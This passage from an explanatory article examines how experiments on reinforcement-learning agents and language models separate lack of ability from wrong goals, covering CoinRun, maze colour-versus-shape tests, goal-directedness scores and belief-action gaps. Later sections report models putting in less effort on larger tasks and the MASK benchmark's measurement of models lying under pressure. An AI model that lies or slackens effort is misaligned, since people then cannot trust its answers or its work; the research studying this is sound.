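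Tree Gridworld, another of Shah's examples, provides weaker evidence of a wrong goal. The agent earns points by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more are standing. As it learned to chop, it cleared nearly all of them and then earned almost nothing for a long time. When it cleared the trees, nothing in its behaviour showed that it could chop sustainably, and it learned to leave enough standing only after much more training.

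The maze experiment based on Hubinger's idea falls in between. Langosco and colleagues first trained a mouse with the cheese always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. This result is as ambiguous as the CoinRun one. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner, and varied the size of the region. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. An agent that can reliably find cheese within such a region has probably learned to detect it there, so if it ignores cheese elsewhere, a complete inability to detect cheese is a less likely explanation.

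The same researchers also tested agents in a maze with coloured shapes. That experiment should be considered separately because one of the objects may not have been visible in the agents' input.

### The agent that followed a bad guide

The agent that followed a misleading partner around the coloured spheres ignored its own penalties, which are information rather than an object. Its training had encouraged it to pay attention to partners. In many runs, a partner that knew the right order was present for part of the time and then sometimes vanished, and the agent learned to follow it and remember the order. Training also included a separate objective, which was to predict the partner's position. Given this training, it is unsurprising that the agent followed a new partner.

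To do better, the agent would have had to notice the penalties, leave its partner and find the right order by trial and error. The scores Shah and colleagues report for it are from runs with a partner. A suitable positive control would run the same network without a partner from the start, to see whether it can find the order from its own rewards and penalties. If it can, it had a better strategy available and didn't use it; otherwise, following the partner may be the only strategy it has.

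### A positive control for CoinRun

The control has to give the network that ran past the coin a reason to fetch a coin from the same place. A test with a single object won't work, because there is always somewhere further right to go. The agents that reached the passable wall went through it. Even a solid wall doesn't remove the goal of moving right, because an agent can keep pushing against it, as Armstrong's did.

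A needed-object test can use this persistence. The experimenter puts a gate across the level just past the coin and programs the gate to open when the character touches the coin. Touching the coin ends the level in the original game, so the experimenter has to change that rule. An agent with the goal of moving right then has to touch the coin to get past the gate.

To learn how gates work, it would have to meet them in its original training, where gems and levers in many different places could open them while the coin stays at the far end. This would produce a new network, so the experimenter must first check that it still runs past a moved coin when no gate is in the way. The full experiment needs four conditions, with the objects in the same places each time:

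| Condition | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Visible coin, no gate | Whether the agent still ignores the coin |
| Visible coin opens the gate | Whether it can find and reach the coin when it needs to |
| Invisible coin opens the gate | How often it touches the coin by accident |
| Familiar gem opens the gate | Whether it understands gates and can reach that place |

Suppose the agent ignores the coin when there is no gate, fetches both the coin and the gem when they open a gate, and rarely touches the invisible coin. Inability is then a poor explanation for why it ignores the coin. If it fetches the gem but not the coin, it probably doesn't recognise the coin, or doesn't treat it as something that could open a gate. If it doesn't fetch the gem either, the control has failed and we learn nothing from it about the coin.

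Some easier tests work with the original networks. One is to build levels that fork into two equally good routes to the right, with the coin on one of them. The agent then loses nothing by taking the coin, much as the chimpanzees lost nothing by choosing 1/1. If it takes that route more often when the coin is visible than when it is invisible, it must detect the coin. Otherwise, it may be either unable to detect the coin or indifferent to it.

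Another test is to repeat the comparison of pictures with and without a coin, but record the actor's choice of moves instead of the critic's estimate. The experimenter would also erase same-sized patches of background, because any change to a picture might alter the output slightly. If erasing the coin has a larger effect than erasing background, the coin influences the agent's choices even while the agent appears to be ignoring it.

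An agent that plays well can lack a basic ability. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes an agent that learned Pong, a game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The agent completely outplayed its opponent, but it could not return the ball when the experimenters hid the opponent's paddle. In a sample of play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle were 99.6% correlated, so the agent could have used the paddle to work out where the ball was. Maps of which parts of the picture affected the agent's play had highlighted the ball as well as both paddles, so they gave little warning that the agent might rely on the opponent's paddle. The agent may also have failed simply because it had never seen a picture with that paddle missing.

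### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt the cheese maze and Keys and Chests, and added a maze in which the cheese lies on a dish during training and away from it in the test. With ordinary training, agents in the first two games generalised properly only when about 10% of the training levels separated the true goal from the wrong one, while 1% was enough in the dish maze.

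The first reports give two kinds of evidence that the agents were competent. The agents did well on ordinary levels, and on the test levels they did well at the wrong goal, such as reaching the corner of a maze. This rules out a general collapse of skill. But neither result required the maze agent, a mouse, to find cheese away from the corner, so neither is a positive control for that ability.

The mice receive an exact map instead of a picture, with a separate layer that marks the square containing the cheese, so the cheese is never hard to make out. But if the cheese is in the corner on every training level, that layer always starts out the same, and the network gains little by learning to use it. The dish maze shows how much the form of the input can matter. The researchers repeated the dish's layer six times to make the dish more prominent. When they included it only once, all the training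 methods were fairly resistant to goal misgeneralization.

Some of their test levels come close to a single-object test by accident. Each square of the maze has a 25% chance of being a wall, and nothing guarantees a path to the corner. Even when the corner itself was open, the mouse couldn't get to it on about 18% of levels. On levels with moved cheese, the corner can also be a wall, so it should be out of reach on roughly

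$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.18 \approx 0.39$$

of them. If the mice often took the cheese on those levels, that would be evidence that they can find it, provided they did so more often than with invisible cheese. The published averages combine these levels with the rest.

The maze experiment by Brown and Young is much larger, with 298 agents, and each test maze contains two objects. It has no single-object test, but it compares every object with every other, which partly makes up for this. If an object loses to one rival but reliably beats another, the agent can detect and reach it. That remains in doubt for objects that lose to almost everything. The agent could also touch an object by accident, because the mazes are only eight squares by eight and it has 200 steps to wander around.

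Many of these agents learned to reach one object and then, in a second stage of training, a different one. Brown and Young found that a preference for the first object's features often survived the second stage. If an agent ignored its first object, we would know that it had once been able to find that object, although the second stage might have eroded the ability. Testing each of the 24 objects alone would add only 24 conditions to the existing 276 and require no new training.

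## A maze experiment in which the ignored object was often invisible

The CoinRun agents and the mice in the cheese maze both pursued a place instead of an object, perhaps because "go right" is a simple rule. Langosco's team therefore also tried a maze where the target was somewhere different in every training level, so that going to a particular place could not substitute for finding the target. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to reach a yellow gem and then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went to the star, apart from occasionally getting stuck in a corner.

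For the 2022 paper, the team trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 runs. The team interpreted both results as a preference for colour over shape.

These choice tests had no control for whether the agent could see both objects. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, set out to reproduce the experiment with the line and found that the agent often couldn't see both.

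### How the line disappeared

The game draws each level as a 512-by-512-pixel image, then shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the agent, so each 8-by-8 block becomes a single pixel. In the game's largest mazes, which are 25 by 25 squares, each square ends up only two or three pixels wide, and a thin line inside it can disappear. In a sample of 100 random levels, Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the line was invisible to the agent about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. When visible, each object appeared as one to four coloured pixels.

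The problem is easy to miss because a person watching the full-size picture would see both objects every time. *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (2022) describes the standard version of this maze, with cheese as the target, as fully visible to an agent that receives 64-by-64 pictures. That may be true of the cheese, but the line is not always visible at that resolution.

The yellow line was probably invisible just as often during training, so the agent would have spent about half its training levels looking for something it couldn't see. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it may have learned to search, for example by following the left-hand wall, as well as to approach yellow lines.

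### How much invisibility can explain

Imagine an agent with no preference between the two objects. If it can see only one, it goes there. If it can see both or neither, it reaches each of them first half the time. Its chance of reaching the gem first is

$$P(\text{gem only}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(\text{both}) + P(\text{neither})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(\text{gem only}) - P(\text{line only})\big]$$

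where "gem only" means that only the gem is visible, and so on. The difference in the last bracket equals the difference between how often the gem is visible and how often the line is, because levels where both are visible cancel out. The result is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 65%, however often the two objects vanish together.

Now take an agent that always goes to the gem when it can see it, and to the line when it can see only the line. It reaches the gem first on the 80% of levels where the gem is visible, plus half of the levels where neither object is. If the objects vanish independently, neither is visible on 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of levels, and the total is 85%. If the gem vanishes only on levels where the line does too, the total is 90%. (It would be 80% if they never vanished together, but there is no obvious reason to expect that.)

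An agent that ignores red lines does about as well. It goes to the gem when the gem is visible, which is on 80% of levels. Otherwise it wanders until it bumps into something, which is the gem half the time. It therefore reaches the gem first on 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 90% of levels.

| Agent | Reaches the gem first |
|---|---|
| Has no preference | 65% |
| Goes to a visible gem, or failing that a visible line | 85% to 90% |
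| Takes no notice of red lines | 90% |
| Langosco and colleagues' agent | 89% |

With 102 runs, the 95% confidence interval around 89% is roughly 82% to 94%. An agent with no preference would score that high less than once in a million experiments. So invisibility inflates the apparent preference for the gem but doesn't explain all of it. But the result doesn't distinguish between the other two agents in the table, and the one that ignores red lines might be unable to recognise them. Both objects were visible on only 40% to 50% of levels, so perhaps 40 to 50 of the 102 runs offered the agent a real choice.

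The calculation makes several assumptions:

- The 102 runs resembled the 100 levels that Ramanauskas and Şimşek sampled.
- An object is either visible or not, although one pixel is surely harder to notice than four.
- An agent that can see neither object is equally likely to find either.
- Neither object stands in the way of the other.

The first assumption would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion. An agent with no preference could reach even 82% only if the percentage of levels with a visible gem were 64 points higher than the percentage with a visible line, and the measured gap is 30 points.

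The last assumption is false. According to *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, the game builds its mazes with Kruskal's algorithm, which leaves exactly one route between any two squares, so one object can block the way to the other. Langosco and colleagues sensibly left out levels where the line blocked the way to the gem, because an agent heading for the gem would have hit the line first. But they don't mention excluding levels where the gem blocked the way to the line, and on those levels any agent reaches the gem first.

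Suppose each kind of blocking occurs on 10% of levels. Of every 100 levels, 90 remain after the exclusion. An agent with no preference always reaches the gem first on 10 of them and does so 65% of the time on the other 80, so its score rises to (10 + 52)/90, or about 69%, still far below 89%.

### The repaired maze

Ramanauskas and Şimşek rebuilt the experiment so that both objects always appeared in the agent's image. They used five-by-five mazes with no padding, which made each square nearly 13 pixels wide. They redrew the lines and gems in pure colours, because the original yellow gem and yellow line were slightly different shades and the red line contained a few yellow pixels. They also removed dead ends from the mazes so an agent could always reach one object without crossing the other.

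The small maze also cut the training time for one agent from about 40 hours on a graphics processor to 40 minutes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek could therefore train over 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million runs.

The experiment measured each agent's preference as the share of runs in which it reached a given object first, and its capability as the average number of steps it took to reach either object. A trained agent took about four steps, and an agent moving at random took 96.

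In such a small maze, an agent often crosses one object on its way to another. To find out how often, Ramanauskas and Şimşek paired a yellow line with an invisible object, much as the CoinRun experimenters had used an invisible coin. The agent stepped on the invisible object first in about 20% of runs. An agent that always aims for the gem should therefore reach it first only about 80% of the time. If it aims for the gem in a share $r$ of runs and for the line in the rest, it should reach the gem first in a share

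$$0.8r + 0.2(1-r) = 0.2 + 0.6r$$

of them. A score of 65%, for instance, would mean that it aimed for the gem in about three quarters of runs.

The first agent they trained preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as the original agent had. They then trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights and training levels. Most reached an object quickly and strongly preferred the gem, but several were just as quick and had no preference. The original result therefore doesn't depend on the line disappearing.

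The researchers then changed the colour of the line. When the same agents chose between a yellow gem and a green line, many preferred the line. With a blue line, some agents became much less able to reach either object. These results would be odd if the agents simply valued colour over shape, because red, green and blue lines all have the right shape and the wrong colour.

### Seeing yellow through separate channels

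The explanation Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose is that the agents don't see yellow as a single colour. A picture reaches the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. These are its colour channels. Pure yellow is full red and full green with no blue, so a network can find a yellow line in the red channel, the green channel or both. Training doesn't favour one choice over another, because they all lead to the reward. On a black background, the objects appear in these channels:

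| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line or gem | Visible | Visible | Invisible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible | Invisible |
| Blue line | Invisible | Invisible | Visible |

Suppose a network has learned to find its target only in the green channel. It can't detect a red line, however large or plainly visible the line is to us. When it has to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it can find only the gem, so it goes there and seems to prefer colour. When it has to choose between the gem and a green line, it can find both, and only the line has the shape it was rewarded for reaching. If it goes to the line, it seems to prefer shape, although the network hasn't changed between the two tests.

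The original game's textured backgrounds use the three colour channels unevenly. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected this was why red and green lines gave such different results. They trained another 100 agents on plain black backgrounds, and the results for the two colours became much more alike. Given a red line and a green line, these agents split roughly evenly between them. Many had no strong preference, which suggests they used both channels.

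If the explanation is right, agents that prefer the green line to the red line should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line, because both preferences would come from relying on the green channel. They tended to, but the relationship was weaker than Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected ($R^2 = 0.56$). One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may also have learned something about shape.

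Another result fits this explanation less well. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where the line appears only in the red channel, and then offered them a yellow line and a red gem. Both objects appear in the red channel, but only the yellow line has the right shape, so the agents should have gone to the line. About half pursued the gem instead, and the researchers say they can't explain why.

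The same agents' behavior with a red line and either a green or a blue one may offer a clue. Some reached the red line first in more than 80% of runs. An agent that couldn't see the other line would still step on it by accident about 20% of the time, so agents that touched it less often were probably steering around it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that these agents may have mistaken the green and blue lines for walls. If such an agent avoids green, it might also avoid a yellow line because yellow contains green, although nobody has tested this.

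An agent that avoids an object, touching it less often than the accidental-contact baseline, must be detecting it somehow, even though it never pursues it.

### The same training with different results

To look for unusual agents, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 more to reach a white line on a black background. White appears in all three color channels, which gives agents more ways to learn the task. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels per pair. The standard error of a preference near 50% is therefore about 1.6 percentage points, so a strong preference in a single agent is very unlikely to be luck.

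Only one of the 512 agents, Agent-439, strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Two others didn't prefer the white line they had trained on to a yellow one, apparently because they ignored the blue channel. Another lost much of its ability when the maze contained two white lines, although both were the object it had learned to reach.

Agent-1278 and Agent-410 both had a very strong preference for blue lines and behaved much the same in tests that included them. When the choice was between a red line and a green line, Agent-410 performed as usual, but Agent-1278's performance broke down. Agent-410 can therefore find at least one of the colours it passes over for blue, while Agent-1278 probably depends on the blue channel and has trouble finding anything without it. The test without blue was needed to distinguish Agent-410's likely preference from Agent-1278's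 likely inability.

Since these agents differed only in their seeds, a positive control that one agent passes can't show that another would pass, even if the two had the same training. This matters for the maze study by Brown and Young, who trained each agent with a single seed. They argue that their many similar training sequences largely substitute for repeated seeds. That is reasonable for averages over many agents, but it doesn't support a claim about what one particular agent can see.

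Brown and Young drew every square of their mazes at 16 by 16 pixels, so their objects shouldn't vanish as the line did. Overall, they found the opposite of Langosco's result, with shape mattering more than colour, but this varied with the target. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black, the colour that attracted their agents least, was also the colour of the walls. These networks seem to have no general preference between colour and shape, and their preference in each case seems to depend partly on which features are easy to pick out.

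### The missing test of the red line

The repaired experiment still doesn't show that agents which ignored the red line were able to find it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured capability by the time an agent took to reach *either* object. An agent that can't detect red lines will go straight to the yellow gem, take about four steps and score as fully capable. Its speed is good evidence that it can find gems and move through mazes, but not that it can detect the line.

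Ramanauskas and Şimşek's set-up makes a better test easy. A black object is invisible against the black background, so pairing it with a visible object produces a single-object test. They describe one such test with a yellow line, but the agents had trained on yellow lines, so there was little doubt that they could reach one. The paper describes no test with the red line alone.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also tested agents in a maze where both objects were black and therefore invisible. Some agents found an object in an average of 38 steps, compared with 96 for random movement. The researchers don't know how, but these agents evidently had some way of searching that didn't rely on seeing the target.

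Experimenters could fill the gap by putting the same agents in a maze with a red line and a black gem. They should compare each agent's time with its own time in the maze where nothing was visible. If they compared it with the random agent's 96 steps instead, an agent that found the red line in 38 steps by blind search would appear to have seen the line.

If an agent reaches the lone red line in about four steps, it can detect the line and get to it. It probably preferred the gem when it chose it earlier, unless the gem's presence made it lose track of the line, as happens to patients with extinction. If the agent takes as long as it does when nothing is visible, it may be unable to detect red lines or uninterested in them.

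Colour channels can help narrow that down. On a black background, erasing the green channel turns a yellow line red. An agent that goes straight to a yellow line but can't find a red one therefore needs the green signal to find its target. That result wouldn't show whether the network fails to register the red signal or registers it but doesn't treat it as a target. To find out, experimenters could check whether adding a red line changes the network's internal activity, or make the red line open a gate to a yellow one.

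## Language-model experiments that measure ability first

Experimenters can tell a language model that a key opens a door, or give it one part of a task by itself, without the retraining that a gate in the red-line maze would require. This makes positive controls much easier to run on language models, and a few teams have built experiments around them since 2025.

### A score that allows for ability

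Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, had language models stack virtual blocks by typing commands. A model that builds a short tower may be bad at measuring blocks, or it may be good at measuring and not have bothered. Everitt and colleagues define *goal-directedness* as a model's propensity to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. They score it by comparing what the model achieves with what it could achieve:

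$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\bar R_{\rm model} - \bar R_{\rm random}}{\bar R_{\rm able} - \bar R_{\rm random}}$$

Here $R$ is the return, or total reward, such as the height of the tower, and bars mark averages. $\bar R_{\rm model}$ is the model's average return, and $\bar R_{\rm random}$ is the average from choosing actions at random. $\bar R_{\rm able}$ is the highest average return that any agent with the model's level of ability could achieve.

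Suppose random stacking gives towers of 14 cm on average, a model using its full ability would average 18 cm, and its actual towers average 16 cm. Its score is

$$\frac{16 - 14}{18 - 14} = 0.5$$

Another model might also average 16 cm but score 1, because it measures too badly to do any better. A score of 0 means that a model did no better than chance, and a score above 1 means that the experimenters underestimated its ability. If an agent has a goal but no ability to act on it, the formula gives zero divided by zero, so the score is undefined, which seems right.

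### Estimating ability from parts of a task

In the simplest task, the model has to build the tallest two-block tower it can from a set of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. It isn't given their heights, but it can measure any block as often as it likes. Each reading contains a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, and the instructions explain that repeated measurements help.

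The positive control is a separate task in which the model only has to estimate the height of one block. Everitt and colleagues record its errors, then simulate an agent that makes the same errors but otherwise plays the full task perfectly. With invented numbers, one round of the simulation goes like this:

1. The program takes a set of blocks from one of the model's real runs. Their true heights are 9.0, 8.5, 8.0 and 6.0 cm.
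2. For each block, it draws an error from the model's record on the single-block task. The errors are +0.3, −0.7, +0.2 and −0.1 cm, so the estimates are 9.3, 7.8, 8.2 and 5.9 cm.
3. It stacks the two blocks with the highest estimates. These are the first and third, and their true combined height is 17.0 cm. The best possible tower was 17.5 cm.
4. It also stacks two blocks at random, for the baseline. If it draws the second and fourth, the height is 14.5 cm.

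After 10,000 rounds, the average of step 3 is the return expected from full use of the model's ability, and the average of step 4 is the random return.

The other three tasks work in the same way but need more abilities. In one, the model is given the heights and must divide all the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. Five blocks allow 15 arrangements, so separate subtasks test whether the model can list arrangements, work out their heights and pick the best. In another, the model must also build the towers, while the program replaces 20% of its moves with random ones and sometimes interrupts with a passage from Wikipedia. The last task includes all of this and also requires the model to measure the blocks.

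### Eight models from early 2025

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues ran each task and subtask with 30 random seeds on eight models: Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash; OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o; and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Much more capable models have since replaced all of them. They also tried models that reason at length before answering, but these often made up the program's replies instead of waiting for them.

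Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall on the measuring tasks could have been due to chance. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking any.

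A model that takes fewer measurements may be working efficiently rather than slacking. In another run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured all four blocks once, then measured only the two tallest three more times each. It averaged 2.5 measurements per block and found the best tower, and measuring a clearly short block again would have been a waste. But most models didn't arrange the blocks optimally, so efficiency can't fully explain why they took fewer measurements.

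Goal-directedness scores differ from plain performance. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built towers almost perfectly when told what to build, but did no better than the other models when they also had to decide what to build, so they got lower goal-directedness scores. No model did this combined task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high because they did about as well as their separate abilities predicted.

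Everitt and colleagues also changed the instructions for Gemini 2.0 Flash on the two-block task. Telling it to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, particularly with five blocks. The model was the same each time, so a lack of ability can't explain all of the original shortfall. Even with encouragement, its performance stayed well below the level predicted from its measuring ability.

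*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) studies motivation more directly. Models rated their own motivation before and after each task and chose between pairs of tasks. The experimenters also used performance as a behavioural sign of motivation. Performance alone can't distinguish a model that isn't trying from one that can't do the task, so it helps that they measured effort separately.

### What a low score could mean

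The score depends on the model understanding how the subtasks fit together. A model that can measure and stack blocks but doesn't realise that it should measure them first will score low because it plans badly. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach. On the three tasks with two towers, however, the instructions had to point out that the first arrangement a model thinks of might not be the best.

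A long conversation could also cause a low score, since language models often do worse with more text to keep track of. The team tested this by taking the Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, although Gemini 1.5 Flash struggled in some of the long conversations. Length therefore explains at most part of the shortfall. But the experimenter decided what the model should do next, so a model that can't keep its place in a long plan would pass this control and still fail the full task for lack of ability.

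The other main assumption is that a short task needs less motivation than a long one. If a model also slacks on the short task, the experimenters will underestimate its ability. This is a real possibility, because the average of $n$ readings of a block of height $h$ has a standard error of

$$\frac{0.1h}{\sqrt{n}}$$

In one published run of the single-block task, Gemini 1.5 Flash measured a 9.46 cm block three times and submitted the average. The standard error of that average is about 0.55 cm, and 30 readings would have reduced it to about 0.17 cm. Nothing limited the number of readings, so the model's recorded "ability" partly reflects how soon it stopped measuring.

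Underestimating ability makes the score too high. If the model in the first example could have built 19 cm towers, its score should be 0.4 instead of 0.5. Everitt and colleagues defend their assumption by noting that the models did worse in the larger tasks and that length didn't explain it. This is good evidence that effort falls in larger tasks, but not that models make a full effort in small ones, so a score of 1 may mean only that a model tries as hard on the full task as on its parts.

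Even when a low score is accurate, we can't infer from it what the model was pursuing instead. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained their models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which would conflict with measuring a block 30 times. The model may be giving up precision for brevity, as a person gives it up to save effort. Brevity would then be a competing goal in a weak sense, but the experiment measures only how fully the model pursued the goal in its instructions.

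### A key that is only sometimes useful

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports what is probably the clearest needed-object test so far. The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model that OpenAI released in 2025. It saw a text map of a maze and moved one square at a time towards a goal square. The instructions asked for the shortest route and explained that a key opens a locked door. The agent picked up the key automatically if it stepped on the key's square.

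| Maze | Runs in which the agent took the key |
|---|---|
| A locked door blocks the way to the goal | 100% |
| There is a key but no door | 17% |
| Two routes are equally short, and the key lies on one | 67.3% |

There were about 100 runs of each kind, and the agent succeeded in every run with the door, so its true failure rate there is probably below 3%. It could see the key, reach it and understand what it was for. As long as the mazes were otherwise alike, inability can therefore explain very little of why the agent usually left the key alone when there was no door to open.

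The agent was supposed to take the shortest route, so leaving the key alone was correct. Surprisingly, it sometimes took the key anyway. In the maze without a door, 75% of its non-optimal moves brought it closer to the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. The instructions also cover keys at some length, which could have had a similar effect.

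The 75% figure needs to be compared with the share of wrong moves that would lead towards the key by chance. Suppose the goal is directly to the right. If the key is up and to the left, two of the three wrong moves lead towards it, but if it is up and to the right, only one does. An agent that chose its wrong moves at random could therefore score 33% or 67%, depending on the layout. The figure is also based on few wrong moves, at most 84 in 100 runs, because the agent's moves were optimal 97.2% of the time and each run lasted at most 30 steps.

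The maze with two routes is better evidence against complete indifference, because taking the key there requires no extra steps. It resembles the forked level that would suit CoinRun. An agent with no interest in the key should choose each route about half the time, unless it prefers one for another reason. Arghal and colleagues also ran the same mazes without the key, so they could check how often the agent passed through the square where the key had been. Their published results don't include this accidental-contact baseline. Success was slightly lower with the key present (71.4% against 75.5%), but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

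An agent that overlooked the missing door would also go for the key. Experimenters could rule this out by asking the model whether the map contains a door.

### Why the team gave up on hidden maps

Arghal and colleagues had also planned to use mazes in which fog hides each square until the agent gets close. GPT-OSS-20B did badly in them, retracing its steps needlessly, walking into walls and heading for dead ends it had already seen. Neither more reasoning nor a record of its earlier reasoning helped. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model at the time, avoided the walls but made the other two mistakes.

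When fog hid part of the maze, an agent that failed to fetch a key might have forgotten where the key was, explored badly or not wanted it. The researchers therefore used only mazes that the agent could see in full. This was sensible, but it limits their results to tasks that need no memory or exploration.

Even with a full map, GPT-OSS-20B made more mistakes in larger and more crowded mazes. Arghal and colleagues trained a *probe*, a small separate network, to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the reconstructed one. They take this as evidence that many errors came from an inaccurate internal map. The evidence is only moderately strong, because there are just four possible moves and a wrong one will often be right on a slightly different map by chance. Conversely, in the smallest mazes, 86.6%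 of the moves that were wrong on the reconstructed map were right on the real one, so the model evidently had information that the probe missed.

### Knowing and failing to act

A model can also have the right information and the right goal and still choose badly. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B in a single 9-by-9 maze with a key and a door. They highlight three cases in which the model walked into a wall even though it correctly answered, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. An observer who knew only that the model could see the wall might have concluded that the model wanted to hit it.

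The team also tried to measure how much of the model's loss came from uncertainty and how much from acting against its own information. They used probes to estimate the model's belief $q(s)$ about its situation $s$, and inferred from its past choices a value $g$ for each situation. If $T(s,a)$ is the situation that follows from action $a$, the *belief-action gap* is

$$\max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\big[g(T(s,a))\big]$$

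The gap is how much worse the chosen action is than the best action given the model's beliefs. The rest of the loss comes from imperfect information about the situation. Across 3,194 decisions, the gap made up about 69% of the loss when the model had to answer immediately and 46% when it could reason first.

These percentages are rough, because the inferred values predicted only 45.2% of the model's actions in new situations after reasoning and 29.2% before it, compared with 25% for guessing. A simpler result doesn't depend on them. In the decisions that the team examined closely, the model's preferred move changed from good to bad 161 times as it reasoned. In 66 of those cases, it correctly answered all six questions about its current situation both before and after the change. But the questions were separate from the decision, so correct answers don't prove that the model used the information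 when it chose.

Similar gaps appear when models decide whether to use a tool such as a search engine. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) measures ability first, counting a tool as necessary only if the model being tested can't reliably answer without it. Most mismatches between whether a model needed a tool and whether it used one arose after the model had registered the need.

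*From Knowing to Acting* (2026) takes the percentage of cases in which a model judged correctly but acted wrongly, and subtracts the percentage in which it acted correctly despite a wrong judgement. On tasks that always required a tool, the result was 42.58 points for the standard version of Qwen3-235B and 1.96 for the version that reasons before acting. A tendency to avoid tools would probably not, by itself, produce such a large gap between the versions. They were also trained differently, though, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap.

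### Newer models managing a warehouse

Deb and Krishnan (2026), in *STOCKTAKE*, looked for the same gap in four newer models. In July 2026, each model managed the stock orders of a simulated electronics importer in 50 scenarios, each lasting 26 simulated weeks. Hidden problems such as port congestion or a failing supplier produced noisy warning signs. The model had to explain its thinking with every order, so the experimenters could first check whether it had noticed a problem and then judge how it responded.

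Their score resembles Everitt's. If $C$ is total cost, it is

$$\frac{C_{\rm floor} - C_{\rm model}}{C_{\rm floor} - C_{\rm reference}}$$

The floor is a simple ordering rule that uses none of the warning signs. The reference is a program that gets the same information as the model and calculates the probability of each hidden problem. In one scenario, costs were \$9,101 for the floor, \$6,932 for the reference and \$8,539 for Claude Sonnet 5, which gives the model a score of 0.26.

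| Model (July 2026) | Hidden problems it named | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 |

All four models detected problems about equally well, usually within a week, but two would have scored higher on average by following the simple rule. Differences in detection therefore can't explain most of the differences in score.

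Deb and Krishnan's scores don't show a difference in goals. Everitt and colleagues compare each model with its own measured ability, while Deb and Krishnan compare all the models with one outside program. A low score may mean that a model doesn't know how to turn a correct diagnosis into a good order. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 5 recognised that the port was congested but stopped ordering because it already had 104 units on the way, although those units were delayed by the same congestion. That looks like bad planning rather than indifference to costs. A further control could give the model a short ordering problem with a known best answer and tell it exactly what is wrong at the port.

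The reference program also had an advantage because it knew the exact probabilities of the hidden problems, while the models had only a description in words. The share of correctly diagnosed weeks that still ended in a shortage is a poor measure of failure to act. Claude Sonnet 5 ran short in 34% of the troubled weeks it diagnosed and 19% of those it missed, probably because severe problems are easier to notice and harder to fix.

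### Establishing a belief before calling something a lie

A model's false statement is ambiguous, much as an ignored coin is, because the model may be lying or may not know the truth. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduces 1,500 test cases that distinguish the two by testing what the model believes.

Each case concerns a fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. One prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, for instance by asking for publicity material that the truth would undermine. In most cases, the experimenters also ask about the fact three times in neutral conversations, and add two indirect questions if it is a yes-or-no question. Another language model extracts the claim from each answer. The claim made under pressure counts as a lie only if it contradicts a consistent belief, so cases where the model has no consistent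 belief or avoids the question are not counted as lies. People who labelled 150 cases by hand agreed with the automatic result 86.4% of the time.

Across 27 models, those that had used more computing power in training knew more facts but had lower honesty scores (the rank correlations were 0.87 and −0.60). Part of the second result comes from ability, because a model can't contradict a belief it doesn't have. Some of the published figures from early 2025 illustrate this:

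| Model | Honest | Lied | Neither | Lies as a share of honest answers and lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
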